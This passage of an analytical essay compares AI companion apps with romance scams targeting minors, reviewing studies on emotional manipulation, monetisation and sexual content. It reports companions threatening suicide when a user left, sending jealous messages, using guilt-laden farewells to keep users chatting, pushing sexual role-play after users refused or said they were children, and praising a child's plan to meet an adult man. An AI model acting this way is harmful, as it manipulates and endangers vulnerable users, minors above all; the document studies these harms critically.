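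The experiment also can't isolate the effect of honesty, because the chatbot that stressed its artificial nature was colder too, and none of the choices was both warm and frank about being a machine. Disclosure probably protects users from the shock of learning that a lover was an impostor, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to prevent attachment or guilt.

### Threats

Amin's scammer controlled him by threatening that the girl would leave, and used this threat to stop him asking questions. Chen and Hiniker report something similar from the woman whose parents opposed the concert. During arguments, her AI boyfriend angrily blocked her until she made an effort to win it back. The arguments also used up her free messages. The study identified no purpose for the blocking like the scammer's, but both users had to repair the relationship to get the affection back.

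Jealousy was more common. When a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI mentioned her boyfriend, her companion asked why she had another man. It responded slightly better when she began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend". When she travelled to his city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming that the companion could be better. The Maoxiang user was role-playing a student in a lecture when her companion, playing the professor, became fixated on a male student sitting beside her. Thorn found that some sextortion victims faced demands to stay in a relationship. The companions' messages had the same aim, but there was no sexual image to back them up.

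The most serious case involves the 21-year-old Character.AI user who had received the proposal. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book she didn't know, and at first it seemed like a gentleman. Later it called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party because she would attract attention. When she tried to break up, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She said this scared her a lot even though it was not a real person, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

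One of the fraudsters in Carter's material also threatened suicide, when a woman asked for her money back. Both messages put responsibility for a death on the person trying to leave. The fraudster was presumably lying about his plans, and a chatbot character cannot kill itself, but the threat still frightened her. This is a single case involving an adult, and the relationship did end.

None of these studies reports a companion threatening to expose a minor, as Mahi's scammer did when he said he would send her pictures to her father. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because Chen and Hiniker interviewed adults and the Reddit study was about overreliance. Robb and Mann found that some teenagers tell companions their real names or secrets, which could be used in such a threat. But nothing in the recorded cases suggests that a companion passed this kind of information to a third person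 or claimed that it would.

AI companions have produced versions of those scammers' threats that depend on the relationship itself: leaving, sulking and self-harm. These threats don't require photographs or contact with the user's family, only that the user cares what happens to the character.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns". A deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, is a design that leads users to act in the product's interest and against their own. Relationship-based patterns exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Some are older than chatbots, such as a button that makes users feel they are disappointing someone by declining an offer, or a cartoon character in an app that urges the player to do something.

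The definition is useful for a comparison with scams because it depends on what a design leads people to do and who benefits, so it can apply even when no one is lying. Chen and Hiniker also write that companies designed companions to hold on to their users, but their evidence for this is weaker. They collected what chatbots wrote and how users felt about it, and had no access to company decisions, so they can't establish whether anyone planned the jealous messages or a model produced them for other reasons.

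### What happens when users say goodbye

The young woman with the Replika decided to delete the app after her exams. Her companion's farewell was so emotional that she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later, the companion said it had missed her.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied goodbyes on a larger scale. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all rather than just closing the app. Users said goodbye in 23% of real conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the most involved users are also the most likely to give the app a chance to respond before they leave.

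The researchers then tested six companion apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o chatted with the app for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app, and two of the researchers separately judged whether each reply was manipulative. They identified six tactics.

At least one tactic appeared in 37% of the replies from five of the apps, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the share to 31% of all 1,200 replies. The conversations were so short that the companions were in effect writing to a stranger. The test did not measure what they would write to someone who had confided in them for months.

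A later experiment involved 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Each chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the apps, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table combines the results of the app test and the experiment.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
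|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user has yet to hear | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or forbids leaving | 13% | 1.59 |
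| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | Says goodbye politely | None | 0.23 |

The widely repeated claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the last column. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell and 3.60 after Jessie mentioned wanting to say one more thing. The multiple is so large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The average stay rose by less than a minute and a half, from 16 seconds to 98. That is a real effect for a single sentence, but the added time is far shorter than Nina's nights on Telegram, which lasted until five in the morning.

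Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after every tactic, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

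Guilt had no measurable effect. The researchers had partly expected this, since people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. The teenagers describe plenty of guilt in their Reddit posts, but about relationships that had become part of their lives. The message closest to a scammer's plea, in which Jessie said that it existed only for the user and needed them, had the weakest effect of the five tested. It might work far better on someone like Amin. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 adults found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but both are too short to show whether such messages work better in longer relationships.

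In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange on a fictional app. Those who saw the restraint message or the needy one were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint at something unsaid was the most effective at keeping people in the chat, but it put them off no more than a neutral farewell did. Open pleading may therefore be bad for business with adults who can close the app and forget it. Attached teenagers are in a different position, and the researchers leave adolescents to future work.

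A participant in the first experiment posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, and another participant commented that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

These experiments show that companion apps produce manipulative farewells and that such farewells can briefly keep adults from leaving. They measured how long adults stayed and what they thought of the message, but not attachment, spending or lasting harm. No minors took part, so the worry that these farewells could keep a lonely 14-year-old up at night is reasonable but still a guess.

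### Did users ask for the jealous boyfriend?

Much of this behaviour could be fiction that users wanted. Someone who picks a character described as possessive should expect it to act that way. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They analysed the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI, which users write to tell the system how a character should behave. Of these descriptions, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% described unequal power, 22% described a violent or abusive character, and 18% described an unhealthy attachment, with words such as "jealous" or "obsessive". All these features were less common in a random sample of characters. One popular character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had recorded more than 133 million interactions.

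Some of the users were probably minors. A fifth of the popular descriptions were set in a school or other place of education, and many Reddit posts about the platform mentioned classes and homework. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s. Teenagers have long enjoyed stories about dangerous lovers, and many of them presumably know what to expect.

The objection is strongest for the evidence from Character.AI, where both the suicide threat and the jealous notifications came from characters. De Freitas and colleagues also picked popular characters at random on three of their six apps, so some of the clinging farewells they counted may have been characters staying in role. Their test could not show whether a possessive reply came from the character's written personality or from the app itself.

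This explanation is weaker for other products. Replika offers a single companion that its maker advertises as caring, and 31% of its farewells were manipulative. The man who was tired of studying was talking to ChatGPT. Even on Character.AI, the person who writes a character is often not the person who talks to it, and the woman who received the suicide threat did not know the book her character came from. The descriptions record what creators wanted, but the chatbots did not always follow them. One Reddit user wanted a character to fall in love slowly, but it proposed immediately after a single compliment.

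Choosing a jealous character also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it writes. A user may enjoy jealousy in a story and still mean it when they say they want to go to bed. Ziba wanted to marry, and Tiam hoped a girl would approach him. Their scammers gave them what they were looking for, which made them easier to deceive but didn't make the deception less harmful.

Users of role-play apps have more control over the other side of the conversation than scam victims do. A user in the collection of teenagers' posts sometimes edited a character's messages when it kept doing something unwanted, whereas Mahi could not change what her scammer sent her. But editing only helps a user who still treats the character as text, and the teenager who felt guilty about a classmate had partly stopped doing so.

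## Does attachment to an AI companion cost young users money?

Melisa sent her scammer small sums because someone she loved asked for them. An AI companion rarely has to ask, because its deployer already charges for parts of the relationship. Companion apps make money from attached users, and some prompt them to pay when their attachment makes it hard to refuse. But the documented cases of payment involve adults, and very little evidence shows what minors spend.

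### How companion apps charge

A monthly subscription lifts the limit on free messages and may also buy longer replies, a better model or extra characters. Some apps also sell pictures of the character or virtual gifts for it.

Many apps price these extras in their own currency, such as coins or gems, which users buy with real money. Users can sometimes also spend the coins on a random-draw game, often called a gacha game, in which they buy a card without knowing which one they will get.

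Attachment can raise a deployer's income from subscriptions, message limits and advertising, but each rewards different behaviour. A subscription brings in the same amount whether the user chats for ten minutes or all night, so the deployer mainly wants the user to renew. A message limit earns money when a user runs out of messages in the middle of a conversation they care about and pays to continue. Advertising income depends on how long the user spends in the app.

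### A walkthrough of five popular apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined how five apps turn relationships into income. They listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the most widely used that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

One researcher followed a three-round script in each app. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, and the second covered everything a user could reach without paying. In the third, the researcher bought a little in-app currency, took out a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled the subscription. The team also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away to see how it responded. Two researchers then independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds.

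The researchers counted 276 deceptive patterns: 87 that hid or distorted information, 100 that steered the user's choices, and 89 in a separate category. They did not require proof that anyone intended to manipulate users. Many of the patterns have nothing to do with love, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X to decline, which could appear in any app. The researchers also disagreed about 12% of the cases in the separate category, including whether some adverts were deceptive or just annoying. The few designs that use the relationship to sell something are therefore better evidence about companions than the total is.

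Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then offered an upgrade when the user tried to read them. Replika showed the companion behind its subscription screen, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika all gave the relationship a level, as in a video game, and higher levels could unlock more "intimacy" with the character.

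The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The Nomi companion wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. The Linky and Replika companions asked for a reason. These were single replies, but they resemble the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected, except that here the user was also cancelling a payment. Four of the apps also gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe.

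All five apps had their own currency. Linky offered random-draw and slot-machine games and put free daily coins on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting them would see the prices. Some apps also gave users currency for turning on notifications or inviting friends. A 14-year-old without a bank card can therefore still earn coins by returning every day and inviting classmates.

Rauh and colleagues tested the apps as new users in November 2025, so they could not see how the apps treat someone who has been attached for a year. They also did not measure how much real customers spend.

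### When the free messages run out

A woman using an app called BIMOBIMO had an AI boyfriend who blocked her during arguments. She told Chen and Hiniker that once her daily messages ran out, "you have to pay for more." If that happened during a quarrel, she had to buy messages to make up that evening. This created urgency, as a scammer's invented emergency does, though a jealous character and a message limit could have that effect without anyone intending it.

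A company can also charge for access to a personality that users already love. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, describes one case. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested. OpenAI responded to what they wanted by bringing the model back, but users on the free version had to pay for it.

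The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) includes interviews with four small developers. One of them, Noé Campo, built a companion site called Seewa AI by himself in three weeks. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," he said. Users can design a custom character for free, but have to pay when they click "create". If someone stops replying for several days, the site automatically emails them about their last conversation. Campo gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

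That email uses something the user confided in order to bring them back, much as a scammer might. Campo can also read every conversation, although the site tells users that their chats are encrypted and private. This false information comes from the deployer rather than a fictional character.

Some of these developers want young users. Dennis Colley said that the core users of his site, HereHaven, were "16 to 25, give or take", and that he was trying to attract people leaving Character.AI after it barred minors. HereHaven doesn't limit free messages, but subscribers get longer replies and can keep several chats going with the same character. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, said that stronger age checks would drive users away. Developers who believe this have a financial reason not to find out which customers are minors.

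Campo's tactics had brought in little money. Seewa had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in subscription income. At its prices of $12.49 and $24.99 a month, that income would come from four to eight subscribers, or 1% to 2% of users.

### What a companion could cost a teenager

Suppose a 16-year-old named Ellie talks to a character on Seewa every night. The site allows ten free messages a day, which she uses up in a few minutes, so she subscribes. Over a year, the monthly payments add up to $149.88 on the cheaper plan and $299.88 on the more expensive one. Both totals are higher than the average loss of about $115 among people under 20 who reported sextortion to the FBI in 2025. This compares only the amounts of money, since a subscription involves no blackmail.

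Ellie can work out what Seewa costs because its subscription prices are in dollars. An in-app currency makes this harder. A hypothetical app might sell 500 gems for $4.99 and charge 120 gems for a picture of the character, so each picture would cost about $1.20. After buying four pictures, Ellie would have 20 gems left, too few for another picture unless she bought more.

The cost of random draws is even harder to work out. If a draw costs 50 gems and the card Ellie wants comes up once in 20 draws, she should expect to spend about $10 to get it, but there is a 36% chance that she spends $10 and doesn't get it. A teenager who sees only "50 gems" is unlikely to do this calculation, and many adults wouldn't either.

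### Advertising in the voice of a friend

A companion could also earn money from a teenager who never pays for anything, by recommending products. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should ban undisclosed advertising in conversations with companions. In one example, a user tells a companion about feeling insecure. It replies with sympathy, then recommends a beauty product in the same caring tone, without saying that the recommendation is an advert.

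Everything the companion says about the product might be true. The problem is that the user mistakes a sales pitch they weren't expecting for concern. By contrast, HiWaifu's full-screen video adverts, which play every time the user opens a chat, are irritating but easy to recognise.

European consumer law may already cover part of this, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to make someone buy what they otherwise would not. Figueroa also cites the American case against Joe Camel, a cartoon character that advertised cigarettes in a style that resembled children's entertainment. But California's and New York's newer laws on AI companions focus on suicide and dependence, and do not address advertising in the conversation.

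So far this is mostly a warning, because companion apps have not fully adopted conversational advertising, as Figueroa acknowledges. General chatbots, though, have begun to experiment with adverts. Claypool says that OpenAI, Snap and Meta have announced plans to use what people tell their chatbots for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising. A targeted advert can be labelled and shown outside the chat, so it need not deceive anyone about who is speaking. But advertising in general chatbots could affect minors sooner, because far more of them confide in these than in dedicated companions.

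A hidden advert would resemble a romance scam more closely than a subscription does. Ellie knows that she is paying Seewa, but she would not know that an advertiser had paid to influence her companion's advice.

### Dating sites and fake admirers

Companies were accused of selling subscriptions with false romantic interest long before AI companions became popular. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued the owner of the dating site Match.com. Anyone could create a free profile, but only subscribers could reply to messages. When a free user received a message, Match emailed them an advert with lines such as "You caught his eye" to encourage them to subscribe.

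The agency alleged that millions of these notices came from accounts that Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent. Match prevented those accounts from emailing its existing subscribers. By Match's own analysis, people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of receiving an advert for a fraudulent message. If the allegations were right, Match was profiting from messages that scammers wrote.

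In March 2022 a federal court dismissed the FTC's claims against Match about fake love interest under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The judge considered the users' messages to be the harmful material and Match's automatic emails merely a tool for passing them on, as Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains. Other claims, including those about a misleading guarantee and difficult cancellation, went ahead. Morris (2025) reports in *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC* that Match agreed to the payment in August 2025. Chen and Hiniker present the case as an example of a regulator restraining "fake love" notifications, but the court had dismissed the claims about them.

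Match's defence would probably be weaker for a company that offers an AI companion, because the company's own system produces the messages. A better precedent is the FTC's 2014 case against JDI Dating, which ran 18 dating sites. Free users received messages from "Virtual Cupids", fake profiles that the company had created, and had to subscribe for $10 to $30 a month to reply. JDI paid $616,165 and agreed to stop using fake profiles, without admitting wrongdoing, according to ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*.

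Two cases involving minors concern anonymous messaging apps. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney accused the makers of NGL of marketing the app to children and using fake messages to sell subscriptions. The makers agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a ban on offering the app to under-18s. The FTC also alleges that the company behind Sendit sent users invented messages such as "would you ever get with me?", then sold them a membership to find out who had written them. The Record reports that the membership cost up to $9.99 a week. A year at that price would come to about $520. In 2022, 116,000 Sendit users reported that they were under 13.

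Sendit is the clearest of these examples of a company allegedly using fake romantic interest to get money from minors. But it didn't involve an AI companion, and the alleged deception was about who had sent the message. A companion that openly presents itself as AI doesn't deceive users about that. Linky comes closest to this kind of deception, because it lets human users chat with one another and floods people with messages without making clear which come from humans. A user who spent coins hoping to meet one of those senders could be in much the same position as JDI's customers.

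### Paying for something the user values

The psychologist Elaine Kasket, whose work Figueroa discusses, calls AI relationships "corporate romance scams". A seller of companions could answer that customers get what they pay for. Melisa thought she was helping a man who loved her, but he did not exist. A subscriber usually knows that the companion is a program, agrees to pay and receives the conversations. The 20-year-old trans man whose companion claimed to share his experience of autism told Chen and Hiniker that it helped his mental health and that "the $40 is worth it". People also pay for novels because they care about invented characters, and this is not usually considered fraud.

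There is some evidence that companions help. Claypool considers these products unsafe for children, but describes a week-long Harvard Business School study in which 15-minute chats with a companion reduced adults' loneliness more than watching YouTube did. In a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% (about 30 people) credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell what would have happened to them without the app, but it would be wrong to dismiss what they said.

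The evidence on longer use is less encouraging. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. Claypool takes this as a sign that chatbots can make loneliness worse, but lonely people may chat more to begin with. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which companion relationships took time and energy from human ones, though only for some groups. Companions can probably relieve an adult's loneliness for a while, but it is uncertain whether the relief lasts or whether these findings apply to 14-year-olds.

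A payment can be unfair even when the buyer benefits. Lili, for example, felt calmer because of her scammer's attention. A fair sale also requires that the buyer understands the price and can stop paying. If an adult chooses a clearly priced plan and can cancel it easily, "scam" is the wrong word. The word becomes more reasonable when an app hides what the money buys, or when the character pleads with the user not to cancel.

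The seller's answer is much weaker when the customer is a minor. A 13-year-old may not be able to work out what gems cost in dollars or judge the odds in a random draw, and may already be attached to the companion when the free messages run out. If the child uses a parent's card, the parent is paying for something they didn't agree to and get nothing from. The child may not notice the cost, so running out of money won't stop them.

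A card offers one protection that Melisa lacked, because parents can see the charge on a statement and cancel the subscription. Fewer than half of the Australian parents whose children had used companions knew about it, so the bill may be how some parents find out. This makes the problem look more like children's video game spending than a romance scam, except that a child who stops paying for a companion may feel they are abandoning someone.

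### What minors actually spend

Evidence of spending by minors is thin. The woman who paid after quarrels was 23. The largest individual sum that Figueroa mentions is the $10,000 a married man spent on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. The market research firm Appfigures publishes data on companion users' ages but leaves out everyone under 18.

Companies may be earning money from teenagers. Lovey Dovey, which Claypool describes as the most lucrative companion product of 2025, has a teen rating in Google's app store, and HereHaven's developer says his core age group starts at 16. But teenagers may use these apps without paying.

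Data from Appfigures suggest that most users pay little. The company counted 118 million downloads of companion apps in 2024 and projected revenue of just over $120 million for 2025, which is roughly one dollar per download, though the years don't match. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism quotes a far higher estimate from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, of about £1.3 billion in revenue in the UK alone in 2024. The two estimates must be based on very different definitions of the industry, and neither separates minors from adults.

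A few people may also spend far more than the average, and some of them could be minors using a parent's card. Most minors probably pay nothing, because many have no card of their own and even at Seewa only one or two users in a hundred subscribed. They are more likely to give the company their time and personal information by watching adverts, returning each day for free coins and telling the app about their lives.

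## Do AI companions press minors for sexual talk or images?

Half of the Iranian scammers wanted only sexual acts or material. Teenagers supplied the material and the scammers kept it, which is how the man who deceived Mahi got something he could threaten her with. In a chat with an AI companion, sexual content mostly goes from the companion to the user. The model writes a scene or the app sends a picture of the character, and the user replies and sometimes pays for more. A minor can still be pressured in such a chat, but usually to take part in a scene rather than to send sexual material.

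### Fifty hours on children's accounts

In 2025 two American non-profits, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested how Character.AI's characters treated users who said they were children. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes how adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. Character.AI did not accept users under 13, so the account for "Olivia" gave her age as 13, but she told each character that she was 12.

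For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that might appeal to someone of that age and already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then had longer conversations with the 26 characters that offered their own ideas and asked questions. The conversations lasted about 50 hours in total.

The researchers counted each reply with harmful content as one instance, regardless of length. They logged 669 instances, roughly one every four and a half minutes, and classified 296 as "grooming and sexual exploitation", the largest of five categories. Emotional manipulation was second, with 173.

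The figure of 296 counts replies, so a single long romantic scene could contribute dozens. The category also includes flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts, cuddling and picking someone up. These are part of grooming when an adult does them to a 12-year-old, but most people who read "sexual exploitation" will picture something more explicit. The report doesn't count explicitly sexual replies separately.

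In the example conversations, a character playing a 34-year-old art teacher swore Olivia to secrecy and then admitted romantic feelings for her. Other characters assured a 12-year-old and a 14-year-old that the age difference did not matter, and one helped a 14-year-old plan to trick their parents into leaving town. Character.AI's filters stopped several scenes as they became explicit.

After one of these interruptions, the character urged Olivia to move to a "private chat" and explained how, although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compares this to the way predators move a child from a public site to a more private channel. The wording is similar, but predators do this to avoid being seen, and here there was no person behind the character who needed to hide. The model probably learned the line from human writing, though the transcript can't show whether that writing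 came from real abuse, fiction or adults trying to get around a filter.

The researchers often encouraged the romantic storylines. Olivia guessed that the teacher's feelings were for her and said that she felt the same. In another chat she told a character that she was ready to go further. Some of the characters were romantic from the start, including two whose names described them as boyfriends. The researchers had no adult accounts for comparison, so they could not tell whether giving a child's age changed the replies. Both organisations campaign for child safety and wanted Character.AI limited to adults, which gave them a reason to count borderline cases. They published the full transcripts, so readers can check the count.

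Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, replied that this kind of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", according to Futurism, though he accepted the company's responsibility to make the platform safer. He has a point, since only a small minority of teenagers use companions for romance or flirting, and few of those can have behaved like a researcher looking for failures. But a safeguard for children also has to work for a child who isn't typical, such as a lonely 12-year-old who flirts back, just as a human teacher would not be excused because a pupil had a crush on him first.

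Character.AI no longer offers minors the service that was tested. It began removing open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, but that change may not be permanent. The company is in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general are concerned that a buyer could reverse its voluntary limits, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

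### An 11-year-old's chat history

Real children's chats rarely become public. The Washington Post's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* (2025) describes one child's chats, based partly on screenshots its reporter reviewed. The girl, whom the newspaper calls R, began using Character.AI in June 2024, around the end of fifth grade. She opened her conversations by saying she was bored or asking what a character was doing. In just over two months, several of the conversations had turned violent or sexual.

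One chatbot character, "Mafia Husband", steered the conversation towards sex. R wrote that she did not want this with him, and the chatbot replied that she had no choice. Her mother read the exchange and assumed an adult predator had written the character's messages, until a detective explained that they came from a chatbot.

That summer R cried at night, had panic attacks and told her mother that she did not want to exist. When her mother first searched her phone and found TikTok and Snapchat, which R was not allowed to have, R began to sob and asked whether her mother had looked at Character.AI. R was afraid of being found out, much as the Iranian girls were, although no character is reported to have threatened to tell her parents. When her parents later told her in her paediatrician's office that she had done nothing wrong, she still had a panic attack. She improved over the following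 months with therapy and more time with friends.

A single case can't prove that the chats caused all of this. R had also been using social media in secret, and she may have gone to dark stories because she already felt bad. But part of Ruoti's objection doesn't apply to her logs, because R was not a researcher working through a list of characters. Her chat began as small talk and turned into a coercive sexual scene, which the character continued after she refused.

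Elizabeth Malesa, a psychologist quoted in the same article, had a 13-year-old patient who used a companion app to explore questions about his sexuality and gender. His questions were fairly innocent, but the conversation soon became sexually inappropriate. He didn't understand why, and kept going partly out of curiosity. In the Reddit collection that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user wrote that a character's sexual advances continued after the user said they were underage.

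### Unwanted advances from Replika

The largest study of unwanted advances by a companion concerns Replika, and most of its evidence comes from people of unknown age. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 English-language reviews posted on Google Play between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and human readers rejected 240 of these as mistakes, leaving 800.

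The researchers sorted the complaints by what had happened. A review could fall into more than one group.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Photos that the chatbot sent or asked for | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic talk followed by an offer of a paid plan | 93 | 11.6% |
| Advances despite a safety setting or a command to stop | 85 | 10.6% |
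| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The 800 reviews with these complaints made up about 2% of Replika's negative reviews, and just under 3% of reviews in the worst month. The researchers did not set out to count people who enjoyed flirting with Replika, who had no reason to complain.

The reviews are useful because so many describe users refusing Replika's advances. Users typed "no" or "stop", marked replies as bad, or chose a setting such as "friend", and the advances continued. One user had chosen "brother" to prevent them. A human who continued after this would be harassing the user. Replika continued because its controls did not work, but the experience was much the same for the user.

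The complaints about paid plans come closest to describing a scam. Reviewers described a companion that started a romantic or sexual conversation, then showed a subscription offer when they wanted to continue. Some received a blurred but recognizably sexual picture, followed by an advert for the premium version. One got such an offer at the seventh message, supposedly because the companion had missed them. Unlike a patient romance scammer, the app sometimes showed a request for payment before the user had formed any attachment, and it offered sexual content in return.

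In 21 of the 800 reviews, the writer claimed to be a minor. These reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear. One said they were in elementary school and that the chatbot had started flirting and calling them a couple. Another reported that Replika continued a sexual role-play after the reviewer said they were a minor. The researchers could not check anyone's age, and they do not say whether any of the 21 saw a premium offer. Most reviewers never mentioned their age, so the number of minors affected could be much larger, but there is no way to estimate it from the study.

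Complaints rose after September 2022, when Replika's characters could first send selfies, including erotic ones from female characters. They apparently peaked that December, when male characters could send erotic selfies too. (The paper gives the peak as December 2023 in one place, but the reviews it studied end before then.) In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company restricted erotic role-play, and the complaints fell sharply.

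The restriction distressed other users who had serious romantic attachments to their Replikas and could no longer flirt with them, as a journalist who now writes for 404 Media reported in 2023. Even so, in the summer of 2024 the company was running adverts that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Rauh and colleagues tried the app in November 2025 but did not test how it responded to a minor. We can't tell from the old reviews whether Replika still makes advances to people who have refused them.

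### Who gains, and what harm remains?

A scammer who talks a teenager into a sexual chat gets gratification from it and can keep a copy, so "sexual favour" is an accurate, if euphemistic, term. An AI companion has no desires to satisfy, and in an ordinary chat nobody is reading along for pleasure. Sexual role-play with a chatbot should therefore not count as a sexual favour, and a count of scam-like losses among minors should leave it out.

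R was a character in the scene, and her objections became part of it. She was under pressure to take part, even though no person was trying to get anything from her. It would therefore also be wrong to describe her experience as exposure to unsuitable content, as if she had come across a film.

The deployer may gain indirectly. Replika's blurred pictures linked sexual interest to a sale, but the reviews do not show that a minor ever paid. Character.AI may have gained more of users' time. R received emails inviting her to "jump back in", and after Olivia stopped talking to the art teacher, she received several emails asking her to return, even though the company's filter had just blocked the character from starting a sexual encounter. A scammer adjusts everything to one aim, but here the filter and the emails worked against each other.

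Part of the demand for sexual content comes from users. Kieserman and colleagues found people on Character.AI forums complaining that characters became inappropriately sexual or violent, but also many who complained that they were not sexual enough. Some of those who wanted more sexual content may have been teenagers. Curiosity about sex is normal at that age, and a 17-year-old who writes a love scene with a chatbot, and can end it at any point, is probably in no more danger than one who reads romantic fiction. Namvarpour and colleagues also found users who resented total bans because they used the apps for comfort and creative writing. One suggested that platforms set sensible limits for younger users and block sexual material. That seems reasonable, and it would have helped R while still letting teenagers use the apps for company or stories.

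The worst part of Mahi's experience was that a man had her pictures and could send them to her father. A minor in one of these chats is spared that because no human is watching, but can still feel shame and fear, as R's case shows. Stanford Medicine (2025) also warns that companions can reinforce distorted views of intimacy and boundaries in adolescents who are still learning how relationships work. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised the researchers on the Character.AI test, makes a similar argument about its scenes between teachers and pupils. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, adds that the risk can sometimes be higher because these products feel intimate and respond to the user. All three claims are plausible expert judgements, but nobody seems to have followed a group of minors over time to see whether sexual chats with a companion change what they expect from a partner.

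A companion can also make a child less safe with real people. In the Character.AI test, a researcher posing as a 13-year-old told a "therapist" character that she had lied to her parents so she could visit a 19-year-old man she had met online. The character praised the plan and advised her on what to wear. It made no advances of its own, and no one had instructed it to help an adult gain access to a child. The man was invented, but a real girl who received that answer could have been in serious danger.

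### Has a companion asked a minor for photographs?

No study, news report or court case seems to document an AI companion asking a real minor for a sexual photograph, though it would be technically easy. Some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed sent their companions photographs of meals and holiday streets, so at least some apps accept pictures, and a language model can produce a request for a picture as easily as any other sentence.

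The closest evidence is the 106 Replika reviews about photos, but that count doesn't separate pictures the chatbot sent from pictures it requested. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi write that Replika solicited sexual photos from users. The only clear request they quote is for an ordinary picture. The companion insisted on having the user's photo and said it needed to "check" their location. Another reviewer complained that Replika suggested "sending sexy pictures", which could mean that either the chatbot or the user would send them. Neither reviewer gives an age.

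Miranda Martone (2025), in *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone*, told a congressional subcommittee that reports had shown chatbots sending unsolicited sexual images or requesting personal photos. The sentence about photos does not mention minors, but it follows survey figures about teenagers, including just over a third who had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. That figure covers discomfort of every kind, though a quick reader could easily take it to mean that chatbots are asking a third of teenagers for pictures.

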